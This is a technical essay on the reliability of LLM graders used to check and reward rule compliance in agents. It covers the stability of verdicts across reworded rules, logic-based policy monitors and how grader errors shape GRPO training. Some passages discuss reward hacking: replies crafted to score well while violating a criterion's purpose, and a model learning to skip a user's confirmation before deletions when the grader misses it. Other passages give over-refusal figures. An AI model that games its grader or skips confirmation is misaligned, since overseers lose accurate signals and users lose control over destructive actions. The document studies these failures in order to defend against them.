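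The template keeps the exception in the same place in every rule. Moving the exception was the rewrite that most affected two of the graders Weng and colleagues tested. The author also has to choose a default, which the original sentence lacks. The checklist breaks the verdict into smaller questions, although the answers can influence each other if the grader gives them all in one call.

With propositions, a program calculates the score, but a plain weighted sum cannot express an exception. Let $D$ be 1 if the agent deleted a file outside the project folder, and let $C$ be 1 if the user confirmed the deletion. An unconfirmed deletion should lower the score by 2 points, so $D$ gets a weight of −2. A confirmed deletion should leave the score unchanged, so $C$ needs a weight of +2. But then an agent that obtained a confirmation and deleted nothing would gain 2 points. Giving the weight of −2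 to the product $D(1-C)$ instead fixes this, because the product is 1 only for an unconfirmed deletion.

A logic program states the exception directly. In the table, ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Ordinary code can check the first two facts against the record of tool calls, which contains the command and the file's location. It can't determine whether "go ahead and tidy up" confirmed the deletion of the log files, so all four forms need a grader to judge that.

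A stricter rule can leave less to judgement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which blocks an agent's forbidden actions as it works. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. One set of rules allows a deletion only if the user asked for something to be deleted and authorised the particular target. The user can authorise a file by naming it or by giving a criterion, such as "the largest file", that a program can apply to the folder listing. Under these rules, "Go ahead and tidy up" would not authorise deleting the log files. But a user who answers "yes" when the agent asks about deleting a file has confirmed the deletion without naming the file, so the developer would need another rule for that case. A function outside the logic still has to decide whether the user asked for a deletion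 at all.

### Rule-Based Rewards

The proposition form in safety training goes back to the OpenAI system that Mu and colleagues described in 2024. An earlier chatbot, Sparrow, also learned from separate rules, but it relied on people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. The OpenAI researchers wanted a language model to do most of that annotation.

They first wrote rules that rank replies by which combination of propositions is true of them. For a request that the model should refuse, a short apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a reply with forbidden content ranks last. They grouped the combinations into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and estimated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions. These products can handle exceptions, which are a problem for a weighted sum.

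A program then fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced the rankings. For this step, a model wrote four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. If reply $a$ should rank above reply $b$, the loss for that pair is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(b) - R(a)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the total reward, including the score for helpfulness. If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Each type of reply has only about 20 weights, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

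The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand and revised the prompts for grading propositions until the verdicts matched the labels well. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, the second largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%, worse than a coin flip. Simple propositions evidently don't make up for a weak grader. The researchers did not test reworded propositions, so their results show what one carefully tuned wording can achieve, but not how stable the verdicts are when the wording changes.

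The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with this reward. Members of the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The last column is the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
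| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-based reward clearly did better overall than the human safety data, mainly because the model trained with it refused far fewer harmless requests. Its lead over training for helpfulness alone was only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The first model trained with the human data refused every harmless request in the evaluation because too few examples marked such refusals as bad. The researchers had to correct the data before making this comparison.

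This is rare evidence from an actual training run. However, no model in the comparison was trained with a reward based on the same rules in ordinary prose, so the results don't show how much the structure contributed.

### RULERS, a locked checklist

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested locking more directly. Their method, RULERS, uses a written scoring guide to score essays, summaries and other texts. They used it only for evaluation, not to train a model.

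A language model first converts the guide into a bundle containing the qualities to assess, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels, and rules for evidence. A program computes the bundle's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Every later call uses the same bundle.

The grader then marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes sentences from the text as evidence. A program checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence cited. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the mark. For example, a grader could quote "go ahead and tidy up" accurately but wrongly treat it as evidence that the user had confirmed a deletion.

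The marks for each quality are added up and converted to a score from 1 to 6. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items total 6 out of 10, which converts to a score of 4. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then combines the scores for all the qualities and adjusts the results to match the distribution of human scores.

On essays, RULERS with GPT-4o-mini as grader reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.708 with human scores, against 0.458 when the same grader gave one overall score directly from the guide. This measure of agreement penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Calibrating the direct scores with the same statistical procedure raised their kappa to 0.541, so calibration explains only part of the gain. However, the procedure had only one direct score per essay to use, compared with several from RULERS.

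To measure the effect of locking, the researchers had the grader reinterpret the original guide each time. Kappa fell from 0.708 to 0.677 on essays and by 0.02 to 0.07 on the other three datasets. The drop on essays is smaller than the standard error of the unlocked result (0.045), so it is weak evidence by itself. The unlocked version also seems to lose the prepared checklist, so the comparison can't separate the effect of locking from that of the checklist.

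Hong and colleagues also compared each original guide with a reversed and a reworded version. Kappa for RULERS stayed fairly stable, but they used only one grader, GPT-4o-mini, and reported only overall agreement with human scores, in which changes to individual scores can cancel out. The final adjustment to the human distribution can also hide the effect of a wording that makes the grader harsher on every text. Some of the rewording is debatable, such as the change from "completely logical" to "flawless reasoning".

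### PL-Guard and ShieldAgent

Logic programs go further by combining the facts entirely outside the grader. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. They wrote the rules by hand with help from GPT-5.5. For each request and draft reply, a language model estimates the probability that each predicate, a statement such as "the reply refuses the request", is true. ProbLog then calculates the probability that the reply breaks each rule. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the chatbot receives an instruction to refuse or to answer more helpfully, depending on the rule.

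The researchers compared PL-Guard with a grader that read the rules as prose and also had the chatbot revise its replies. The test set, XSTest, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. A separate language model classified the chatbot's replies as harmful help on 6.0% of the harmful prompts with the prose grader and 0.5% with PL-Guard. But the chatbot refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts with the prose grader and 14.4% with PL-Guard. PL-Guard therefore led to 11 fewer harmful replies and 23 more needless refusals, so the logical form made the system stricter but not clearly more accurate.

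In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, a request that XSTest classifies as harmful. The model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply contained harmful instructions. ProbLog multiplied these to get 0.006, and the reply passed. The calculation was correct, but the model had missed the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues note that the benchmark's label is debatable, since the reply only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

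Multiplication also makes the verdict depend on how the author divides a rule into predicates. Suppose the grader is 80% sure of each fact about the deleted logs. If the rule has two predicates, "deleted a file outside the project folder" and "the user did not confirm", the probability of a violation is 0.64. With three predicates it is 0.51, and with four it is 0.41, which is below the threshold. The rule means the same each time, so dividing it differently can change the verdict, just as rewording it can. In the PL-Guard experiments, however, going from 4 predicates to 16 slightly reduced both kinds of error, and 24 predicates did as well as 16.

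*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies logical rules to agent trajectories. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from long documents and translate them into temporal logic, which can express the order of events, for example that a confirmation must come before a deletion. It then splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. When the agent acts, a language model and other tools decide which predicates are true, and a program checks the relevant rules.

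Each rule also has a learned weight, because treating every rule as absolute can produce many false alarms. The system compares the probability of the situation with and without the proposed action, and allows the action if the probability does not fall too far. If an action breaks one rule with weight $\theta$ and no others, the change in probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}} - \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

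For a weight of 2 this is −0.76, and for a weight of 0.2 it is −0.10. A developer who tolerates a drop of 0.2 would block the first action and allow the second. A "must not" clause can therefore become a mild preference if the training data give it a low weight.

On the researchers' own benchmark of web agents, ShieldAgent classified about 91% of trajectories correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. GPT-4o, checking the written rules one at a time, classified about 82% correctly, with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. That baseline flagged a trajectory as soon as it found one violation, so every rule it checked was another chance for a false alarm. ShieldAgent also had specially trained models and a memory of earlier checks, so the logic was not its only advantage. Neither this study nor the one on PL-Guard tested reworded rules or used the verdicts for training.

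### When the translation is wrong

Translating a rule into a structured form is itself sensitive to the rule's wording. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where language models translate theorems into formal languages that a computer can check. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that close paraphrases of a theorem changed both the meaning and the validity of two models' translations. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) covers seven models and attributes most of the sensitivity to code that fails to compile rather than to changes in meaning. Compilation failures are less dangerous because the developer sees them before using the rules.

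*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that translating the same text twice may give different results. When Hong and colleagues converted their essay guide three times, the kinds of evidence required varied, and one version included a checklist item with no basis in the guide. They rely on locking for stability and do not assume that the conversion is repeatable.

Locking a translation also preserves any mistakes in it. Palumbo and colleagues translated one airline's customer-service rules into Datalog five times. They revised each translation until its decisions all matched those of a language model judge on a set of recorded conversations. On new tasks, agents working under these rules had success rates from 67% to 100%, depending on the translation.

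Most of the failures were cancellations that the translated rules wrongly blocked. Under the airline's rules, a customer who relies on travel insurance needs a covered reason to cancel, but the faulty translation required such a reason for every cancellation. The recorded conversations contained only three cancellation decisions, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed a check against them.

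Such a misreading becomes a shared error that the grader applies consistently. Comparing several independent translations before choosing one can help the developer find it. If two translations give different verdicts on a new case, either at least one is wrong or the original rule is ambiguous.

### Exceptions and vague terms

Some formal languages can't express exceptions. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences from software documents into rules about who may access what. A language model fills in a template with the person, action, resource and condition, and an ordinary program converts the template into the final rule. The template can record a condition such as "after registration closes", but the software that enforces the rules can't check it. This affected 98 of the 715 permissions.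 The rules can either grant these permissions at all times or leave them out for another program to check, and the researchers recommend leaving them out.

Vague terms are harder to handle because a formal name can make them look precise. If a rule forbids "consequential" actions without permission, a logic program might contain the predicate `consequential(A)`, but the grader still has to decide which actions are consequential. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking a vague scoring guide leaves it vague. Mu and colleagues expect propositions to be less suitable for subjective tasks such as judging an essay. They suggest using rules for the parts that are easy to specify and human preferences for the rest.

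Another option is to reject unclear rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates written access rules into Rego, a programming language for such rules. The tool accepted 389 of 485 statements and rejected the rest as too ambiguous or not explicit enough about permissions. This may work for access control, where an administrator can rewrite the rejected statements. But if a fifth of the rules were dropped from a reward, the model would not be penalized for breaking them. A developer would have to clarify those rules or keep them as prose for a grader.

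### Checking the form before locking it

The best reply to the risk of a permanent mistake is that people have only one text to check. They can't inspect every verdict in a training run, but they can read a checklist carefully before it starts. ShieldAgent and *QuadSentinel* (2025), a safety system for groups of agents, both let experts review their rules. *interwhen* (2026) also translates the rules once, into code that checks an agent's actions. Reviewers need no special training to read a template or checklist, but to check a logic program they must understand both its language and the original rules.

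Back-translation makes a formal rule easier to review. A program or language model turns the rule back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. In the pipeline used by Palumbo and colleagues, the back-translating model does not see the original text, so it can't copy details from there that the formal rule lacks.

Habib and colleagues measured how well such a check works. They marked the translations themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one, and judged 95.7% of sentences to be faithfully translated, which left 31 errors. Back-translation and a few simple automatic tests flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors.

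The check missed three of the four translations that had lost a condition, which is a concern for rules with exceptions. If the deletion clause lost its exception, the back-translation would read "The agent must not delete files outside the project folder." A judge checking whether the original contains this rule might well accept it, because most of the words match. The judge should also have to list every condition in the original and find each one in the formal rule.

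Labelled cases test the rules' behaviour rather than their wording, provided the labels are independent of the translation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy automatically generated tests for 371 translated rules. The rules passed 98.9% of the tests in which they should deny access and 82.2% of those in which they should allow it. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the rules deny access by default and a rule that denied everything would pass all of those tests. The researchers attribute most of the other failures to the tests themselves. They also warn that the rules and tests come from the same reading of the text, so a misunderstanding could appear in both.

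People should therefore use the original rules to label at least some of the cases, including examples that fall inside and outside every exception. For the deletion clause, the set should include an unconfirmed deletion, a clearly confirmed one, a confirmation for a different file, and a general instruction such as "tidy up". The airline translation would have failed a test with just one legitimate cancellation that did not depend on insurance.

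Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit in *PReMISE*. They treat a rule text as a measurement specification, so the same grader with two different texts counts as two measuring instruments. The audit checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether the scores are reliable, whether they match human preferences, and how easily a bad reply can earn a high score. They applied it to six methods of producing criteria, again without training a model on the scores.

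The researchers' own method produced the best-formed criteria, but AgentEval, which derives criteria from a description of the task, was the most stable under paraphrase. Even AgentEval's scores under the original and paraphrased criteria had an average rank correlation of only 0.70. So a structured list of criteria can still be sensitive to wording, which is a reason to keep the exact text fixed as well as the structure.

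The audit also found that reliable scores can be easy to exploit. A language model wrote replies meant to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion, and 46.4% of them succeeded. Roy and colleagues then revised the criteria, for example by capping the score in certain cases or stating what the grader should not reward. This reduced the success rate to 36.0% and barely changed agreement between graders. A developer who finds such a loophole during training has to change the locked text and then repeat the checks.

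## Whether a stable grader still follows the rule

A program that returned "violation" for every trajectory would pass every stability test described so far, with no repeat noise and an excess flip rate of zero. A grader that judged each trajectory by how bad it looked overall, without using the rule text, would be harder to spot. Its verdicts would vary between trajectories and might often be right, but no rewording could change them. Stability is therefore useful only if verdicts still respond to changes in the rule's meaning, and the four approaches differ in how well they preserve that response.

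### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which comes from psychology and education research, distinguishes a test's reliability (whether repeating it gives stable results) from its validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to language models used as graders. Repeat noise lowers a grader's reliability, and shared error lowers its validity.

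An example from Weng and colleagues shows how stability and following the rule can conflict. An agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The grader called the trajectory unsafe in all three identical runs, but safe when the exceptions came first. The researchers count this change as a failure of stability. But if the agent was right to refuse, the repeated "unsafe" verdict was wrong and the change to "safe" corrected it.

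Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a grader with two numbers:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{edit that should not matter}) \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{edit that should change it})$$

The program that always answers "violation" has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. The researchers prove that every combination of the two is possible, so a grader with a high $S$ can have any $R$. They also tested seven graders on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. At settings where the graders were very stable ($S = 0.945$), $R$ was only 0.319. The graders were 12 percentage points worse at detecting edits that made a claim more confident than edits that made it cover more situations.

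These edits changed the text being graded, not the criterion, so they are indirect evidence about edits to rules. Still, changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" resembles changing "should avoid" to "must not".

Voting can raise or lower $R$, though Chen and colleagues see no reason to expect that averaging verdicts would change it. Suppose a grader flags a deletion for 90% of a rule's wordings, and for 60% after an edit that permits the deletion. A single verdict from before the edit differs from one after it 42% of the time, but majority votes of five differ only 32% of the time. If the edit had lowered the share to 40%, voting would have raised the rate of disagreement from 58% to 68%. An ensemble therefore amplifies a grader's response to a changed rule only if most wordings already lead to the new verdict.

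### A test with two sides

A test of whether a grader follows a rule text needs both equivalent rewrites, which should not change the verdict, and small edits that change the correct verdict. The strict and lenient rule texts of Weng and colleagues show that a grader does not ignore its instructions entirely, but not that it responds to anything beyond their tone.

Changing a ban on completing an operation into a ban on attempting it is a subtler edit. *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that the two bans can lead to different verdicts on the same failed tool call. If an agent tries to delete the log files and the system refuses permission, the agent has broken a rule against attempting the deletion but not a rule against deleting. A developer can score such pairs as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does for images, counting a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A grader that always gives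 the same answer then scores zero instead of half.

With pairs, a grader could still take a shortcut by learning that harsh-sounding rules usually go with violations. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by combining each of two rules with each of two scenarios. The table applies their design to file deletion. In both trajectories, the user has said only "go ahead and tidy up".

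| Rule | Agent deletes a file outside the folder | Agent deletes a file inside the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the folder, the user must confirm each deletion. Inside it, a general instruction is enough. | Violation | Allowed |
| Inside the folder, the user must confirm each deletion. Outside it, a general instruction is enough. | Allowed | Violation |

Each rule and each trajectory appears once with each verdict, so a grader needs both to work out the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets like this from eight areas of regulation. In one, both rules give different balance limits for retail and institutional bank accounts, but the second rule swaps the limits. A grader that guessed at random would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of sets.

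LPG, the fine-tuned grader that trains on constantly changing lists of rules, got 1.0% of sets right. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, got none right when it had to answer immediately, but 74.4% in a sample of about 40 sets when it could reason step by step first. The comparison used one prompt and gave the reasoning version more computation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer should let the grader reason before worrying about its wording.

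A second test of LPG shows that a grader can be stable and still miss a change in what the rule allows. LPG flagged 182 of 200 violations. When the researchers reordered the rules, 92.5% of its verdicts stayed the same, and it cited the position of the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced the violated rule with its partner, which allowed the same conduct, only 7.1% of the verdicts changed. A developer who checked only stability and citations would not have found this problem.

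Sadhu and colleagues call this "rule blindness", which may be too general. The two rules differ only in which limit applies to which category, so the grader has to compare numbers, which LPG's training did not focus on. LPG also flagged about nine in ten cases both before and after the swap, so on this material it was close to the program that always answers "violation". Removing the violated rule changed 44.5% of its verdicts, so it did not ignore the rule text completely.

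Removing all the rules is too easy a test of whether a grader follows them. When Li and colleagues did this, DynaGuard-8B mostly defaulted to "safe", as it should. But when they removed only the violated rules, it usually kept its verdict. Evidently the verdict depended on having some rules in the prompt, but often not on the violated ones.

Accuracy on a public benchmark can't replace these tests. On DynaBench, Sadhu and colleagues measured how often LPG scored a random violation higher than a random harmless case. It did so 68% of the time with the correct rules, 69% with rules from an unrelated case, and 91% with no rules.

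### Reversing the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* provides strong evidence that graders ignore rules. It used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with replies written by Gemma-7b and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B turned each criterion into its opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the same reply under both versions. Qwen's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's.

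In most of the remaining cases, the grader marked the reply as failing both versions (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama). Some of these verdicts could be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to recommend a second blood-pressure drug, and the reversed version requires it to advise against one. A reply that mentions no drug fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend a second drug", guarantees that the verdict should reverse. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand but reported no pass rate, so this check is much weaker than the unanimous certification that Weng and colleagues required for their equivalent rewrites.

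The grader also did poorly on a companion test of the basic task. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The grader judged that only the first reply satisfied the criterion in 37.7% of the pairs, and that only the second did in 17.8%. Across all pairs, its verdicts were correct for 59% of the replies written to satisfy a criterion and 60% of those written to violate one. Either the grader was barely better than a coin flip, or many of the replies did not satisfy or violate the criteria as they were meant to.

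The experiment therefore shows that a small grader can give the same verdict after a criterion is reversed, but it doesn't show how often a current grader would. Weng and colleagues tested newer graders, which almost always graded more leniently when the rules became more lenient.

### Harsh words and harsh rules

An instruction can change a grader's tone or the rule it applies, and a good grader should respond mainly to changes in the rule. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested this on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each exam out of 35 points, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

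The researchers gave the graders a "strict" introduction that called the grader a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and forbade partial credit for tasks that do not run correctly. The table shows the average error against the human marks, in points, for three open-weight graders. An error of about 26 means practically every student got zero.

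| Grader | Neutral | "Harsh" alone | With minimum score | With no partial credit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The two sentences about credit affected the error far more than the adjective did. When the researchers kept both sentences and described the grader as "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the error varied by only 0.94 to 2.15 points across five models. Mistral-Small-24B gave almost everyone zero even when it was described as "fair".

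This pattern is partly right, because the sentences change the marking rule and the adjective does not. The human marks followed the original rule, so even a grader that applied the new rule perfectly would differ more from them. But the new rule does not call for giving everyone zero. In one case, both human graders had given full marks on a 12-point question, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed 10 points' worth of completed work in its explanation and then awarded 0. The test therefore has to check that the new verdicts are correct, not just that they change a lot when the rule changes.

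The researchers then fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from this exam and another. Harsh introductions had added as much as 20 points to the original models' error, but they added at most 0.32 after fine-tuning. Habibullah and colleagues regard this as a repair, which it is if an instructor added the introductions carelessly. But if the department had really abolished partial credit, the fine-tuned graders would apparently have kept awarding it, because the human marks they were trained on never depended on the introductions.

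With one exception, models fine-tuned on only one exam also became more accurate on the other, which suggests that they did not simply memorise the exam they were trained on. Fine-tuning improved the models' grading but made them less responsive to an instruction, and a test of accuracy under the original rule would show only the improvement.

### Edits that pass the benchmark

Even a developer who checks every edit against human labels can miss a change in the grader's behaviour. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking edits to grading criteria that preserved benchmark performance but lowered accuracy by up to 27.9% in the domain where the grader was meant to work. The researchers call this "rubric-induced preference drift". The shifts had a consistent direction, and models trained on the graders' preferences acquired the bias too.

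The 27.9% is the worst case, so we can infer little from it about the typical edit. But it is a good reason to test graders on trajectories from the model in training as well as on a public benchmark. A rewrite of the deletion clause could leave every verdict on ordinary office tasks unchanged and still make the grader more lenient about command-line tools.

### The deletion clause under each approach

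A prompted grader is the easiest to test, because the developer only has to edit the prompt, but the flip rate alone doesn't show whether the grader follows the edited rule. When Weng and colleagues weakened "must not" to "should avoid", GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed only 1.2 percentage points more often than on a rerun. Many trajectories are plainly safe or unsafe under either wording, and nobody labelled which verdicts should have changed, so the grader could have read the weaker duty correctly or overlooked it. For the agent that deleted the logs, the developer would have to decide whether "should avoid" excuses the deletion, then compare the grader's verdict with that answer.

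A paraphrase ensemble can mix two different rules. Suppose four wordings use "must not" and a fifth uses "should avoid". The grader flags the deleted logs under the first four and correctly excuses them under the fifth. The mean is 0.8, the same as when the grader made a mistake under an exception-first wording. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the mean, but can from the separate verdicts. If one wording is more lenient across many trajectories, the developer should compare its text with the original. The ensemble can't expose a grader that misses the difference between "must not" and "should avoid", because all five verdicts would agree and the developer might mistake that agreement for confidence.

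Fine-tuning on loose paraphrases can create that blindness. Suppose a grader correctly gives the deletion a violation probability of 0.9 under "must not" and 0.3 under "should avoid". If the training data treat the two wordings as equivalent, a squared consistency penalty is 0.36 for this grader and zero for one that answers 0.9 to both. As training closes the gap between the two scores, the flip rate on similar paraphrases falls, so the grader appears to improve. Only an edit that should change the verdict exposes the fault. Checking that the grader names the right clause isn't enough, as LPG's citations showed.

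The remedy is to train on changed rules as well as reworded ones, as *SingGuard* does. Its training uses other models to check that each newly written rule applies to the case, and it presents rules as full text, summaries or bare titles. If a clause has exceptions, the correct label must be recomputed for each version. A title such as "No deletions outside the project folder" omits the user's right to confirm such a deletion, so a label that depends on that exception no longer follows from the text.

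A canonical form makes the strength of the duty explicit. The checklist questions are the same for "must not" and "should avoid", so the difference has to go into the weight, perhaps −2 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The form also fixes one reading of "confirmed". "Go ahead and tidy up" is not enough if the question is "Had the user confirmed this deletion?", but it is enough if the question is "Had the user approved the clean-up?", and the agent then passes every time.

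With a prose rule, the grader may make such a choice without stating it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines comparisons in which the written criteria do not determine a winner, for example because they leave open how to weigh one quality against another. In 577 cases, graders chose the same winner whichever answer came first, although the criteria did not support that choice. They always chose the answer that met more of the criteria, a way of deciding that the test had banned.

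With a canonical form, its author chooses how to interpret the rule instead of leaving that to the grader, and a reviewer can read the form and object. But once the developer locks the form, the verdicts don't show that the original clause allowed another reading. The grader also no longer sees that clause, so if the clause's owner later changes "confirmed" to "confirmed in writing", the old checklist will keep producing consistent verdicts under the old rule. A test of this approach therefore has to edit the source clause and check whether the change carries through the translation to the verdict.

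## What grader instability does to the model being trained

During training, a wrong verdict from the grader changes the model, which then produces new trajectories for the grader to judge. The harm depends on the other trajectories in the same group and on whether the model can learn to cause the error.

### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update makes a trajectory's text more or less probable. If $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

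$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a simple formula for the advantage when rewards are yes-or-no. If $n^+$ trajectories pass and $n^-$ fail, each pass gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. By the same algebra, each failure gets $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$.

Suppose the model attempts the clean-up task eight times, and the reward is 1 for complying with the deletion clause and 0 for violating it.

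| What the agents did | Grader's verdicts | Advantage if passed | Advantage if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven comply, one violates | All correct | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven comply, one violates | One compliant agent also flagged | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Seven comply, one violates | Violation missed | 0 | none flagged |
| All eight comply | All correct | 0 | none flagged |
| All eight comply | One agent flagged | +0.38 | −2.65 |

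In the second row, a single false flag moves a compliant agent from +0.38 to −1.73. It also reduces the penalty for the real violation from −2.65 to −1.73, so the update penalizes both agents equally. In the last row, a group that should have had no effect on the model produces the largest penalty in the table.

Groups in which every attempt passes become common as training goes on. At one late checkpoint in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of compliant trajectories at random, about 15% of fully compliant groups of eight will contain at least one false flag. Once the model complies 99% of the time, 1,000 trajectories will contain about 10 real violations and 20 false flags, so most penalties will be mistakes.

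Random false flags push the model in no consistent direction, so they largely cancel over many training steps. Errors caused by a rule's wording are less likely to cancel, because they tend to depend on what is in the trajectory. For example, if one wording makes the grader flag agents that quote the user's instruction, the model learns to stop quoting it.

A paraphrase ensemble gives limited help here if its rewards are averaged. Suppose all eight agents comply, but one is flagged under one of five wordings. Its mean reward is 0.8, and the others get 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small gap, so the flagged agent's advantage is again −2.65, the same as if all five wordings had flagged it. A majority vote would give all eight agents a reward of 1 and avoid the penalty. So although the mean is the better reward for a single close case, it can do worse than a majority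 vote in a group whose rewards are otherwise equal.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers* that one remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. The agent's advantage would then be −0.175, a fifth of the −0.875 for a unanimous flag. The problem also shrinks when the rewards in a group differ for other reasons, such as whether the agents finished the task, because this increases the standard deviation.

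### When a lenient wording cancels out

Subtracting the group mean removes anything that raises every reward in the group equally. If one wording makes the grader score every trajectory 0.1 higher, the advantages stay the same.

Something similar holds for random errors in yes-or-no verdicts. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of violations that the grader passes and $\rho^-$ the share of compliant trajectories that it flags. A violation then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a compliant trajectory earns $1-\rho^-$, so the gap between them is

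$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Suppose a lenient wording passes 30% of violations and flags 10% of compliant trajectories. Violations then receive an average reward of 0.3, and compliant trajectories 0.9. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.3 that both receive, but the gap between them is 0.6, where a perfect grader's would be 1. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training with group-normalised rewards still moves in the right direction under random errors as long as $J$ is above zero.

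In practice, leniency is rarely this uniform. Suppose the grader puts the probability of a violation at 0.9 for an agent that had no instruction to clean up, and at 0.6 for one that was told to "tidy up". With a threshold of 0.5, a wording that lowers both probabilities by 0.2 changes only the second verdict. The model then learns that a vague instruction is enough. If the reward were the probability itself, as in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, the equal shifts would cancel.

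Leniency also fails to cancel when it makes a clause pass for every trajectory. The clause then doesn't affect the update, and trajectories are compared only on finishing the task and reporting what the agent did. Finally, leniency fails to cancel if the developer uses different wordings within one group.

Errors tend to cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined rule-based checkers on about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight of them are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin rightly warns that a group of eight averages out much less error than its size suggests. But if a checker wrongly rejects all eight answers, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing false from the group. The damage comes from groups in which the checker accepts some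 correct answers and rejects others.

### One wording, a random wording or several at once

A developer can keep one wording of the rule for the whole run, draw a new one at random for each training step, or average several at every step. Suppose an agent gains 0.1 in reward on average by skipping the confirmation question, because some users never answer it, and loses 0.5 when a deletion is flagged. The grader misses the violation under the exception-first wording and catches it under four other wordings.

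| Wording used in training | Average gain from skipping the question |
|---|---|
| Exception-first wording throughout | +0.1 |
| One of the other four throughout | −0.4 |
| A random wording at each step | −0.3 |
| Mean of all five at each step | −0.3 |
| Majority of all five at each step | −0.4 |

With a fixed wording, the result depends on which one the developer chose. The random wording and the mean of five have the same average reward, since 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3. The random wording needs only a fifth of the calls, but it is noisier because one step in five rewards the violation. If four of the five wordings missed the violation, skipping the question would break even on average under the random wording and the mean, but the majority vote would reward it. If all five missed it, every method would teach the model to skip the question.

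These averages are taken before normalisation, which can change the balance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that equal average rewards do not guarantee equal average advantages.

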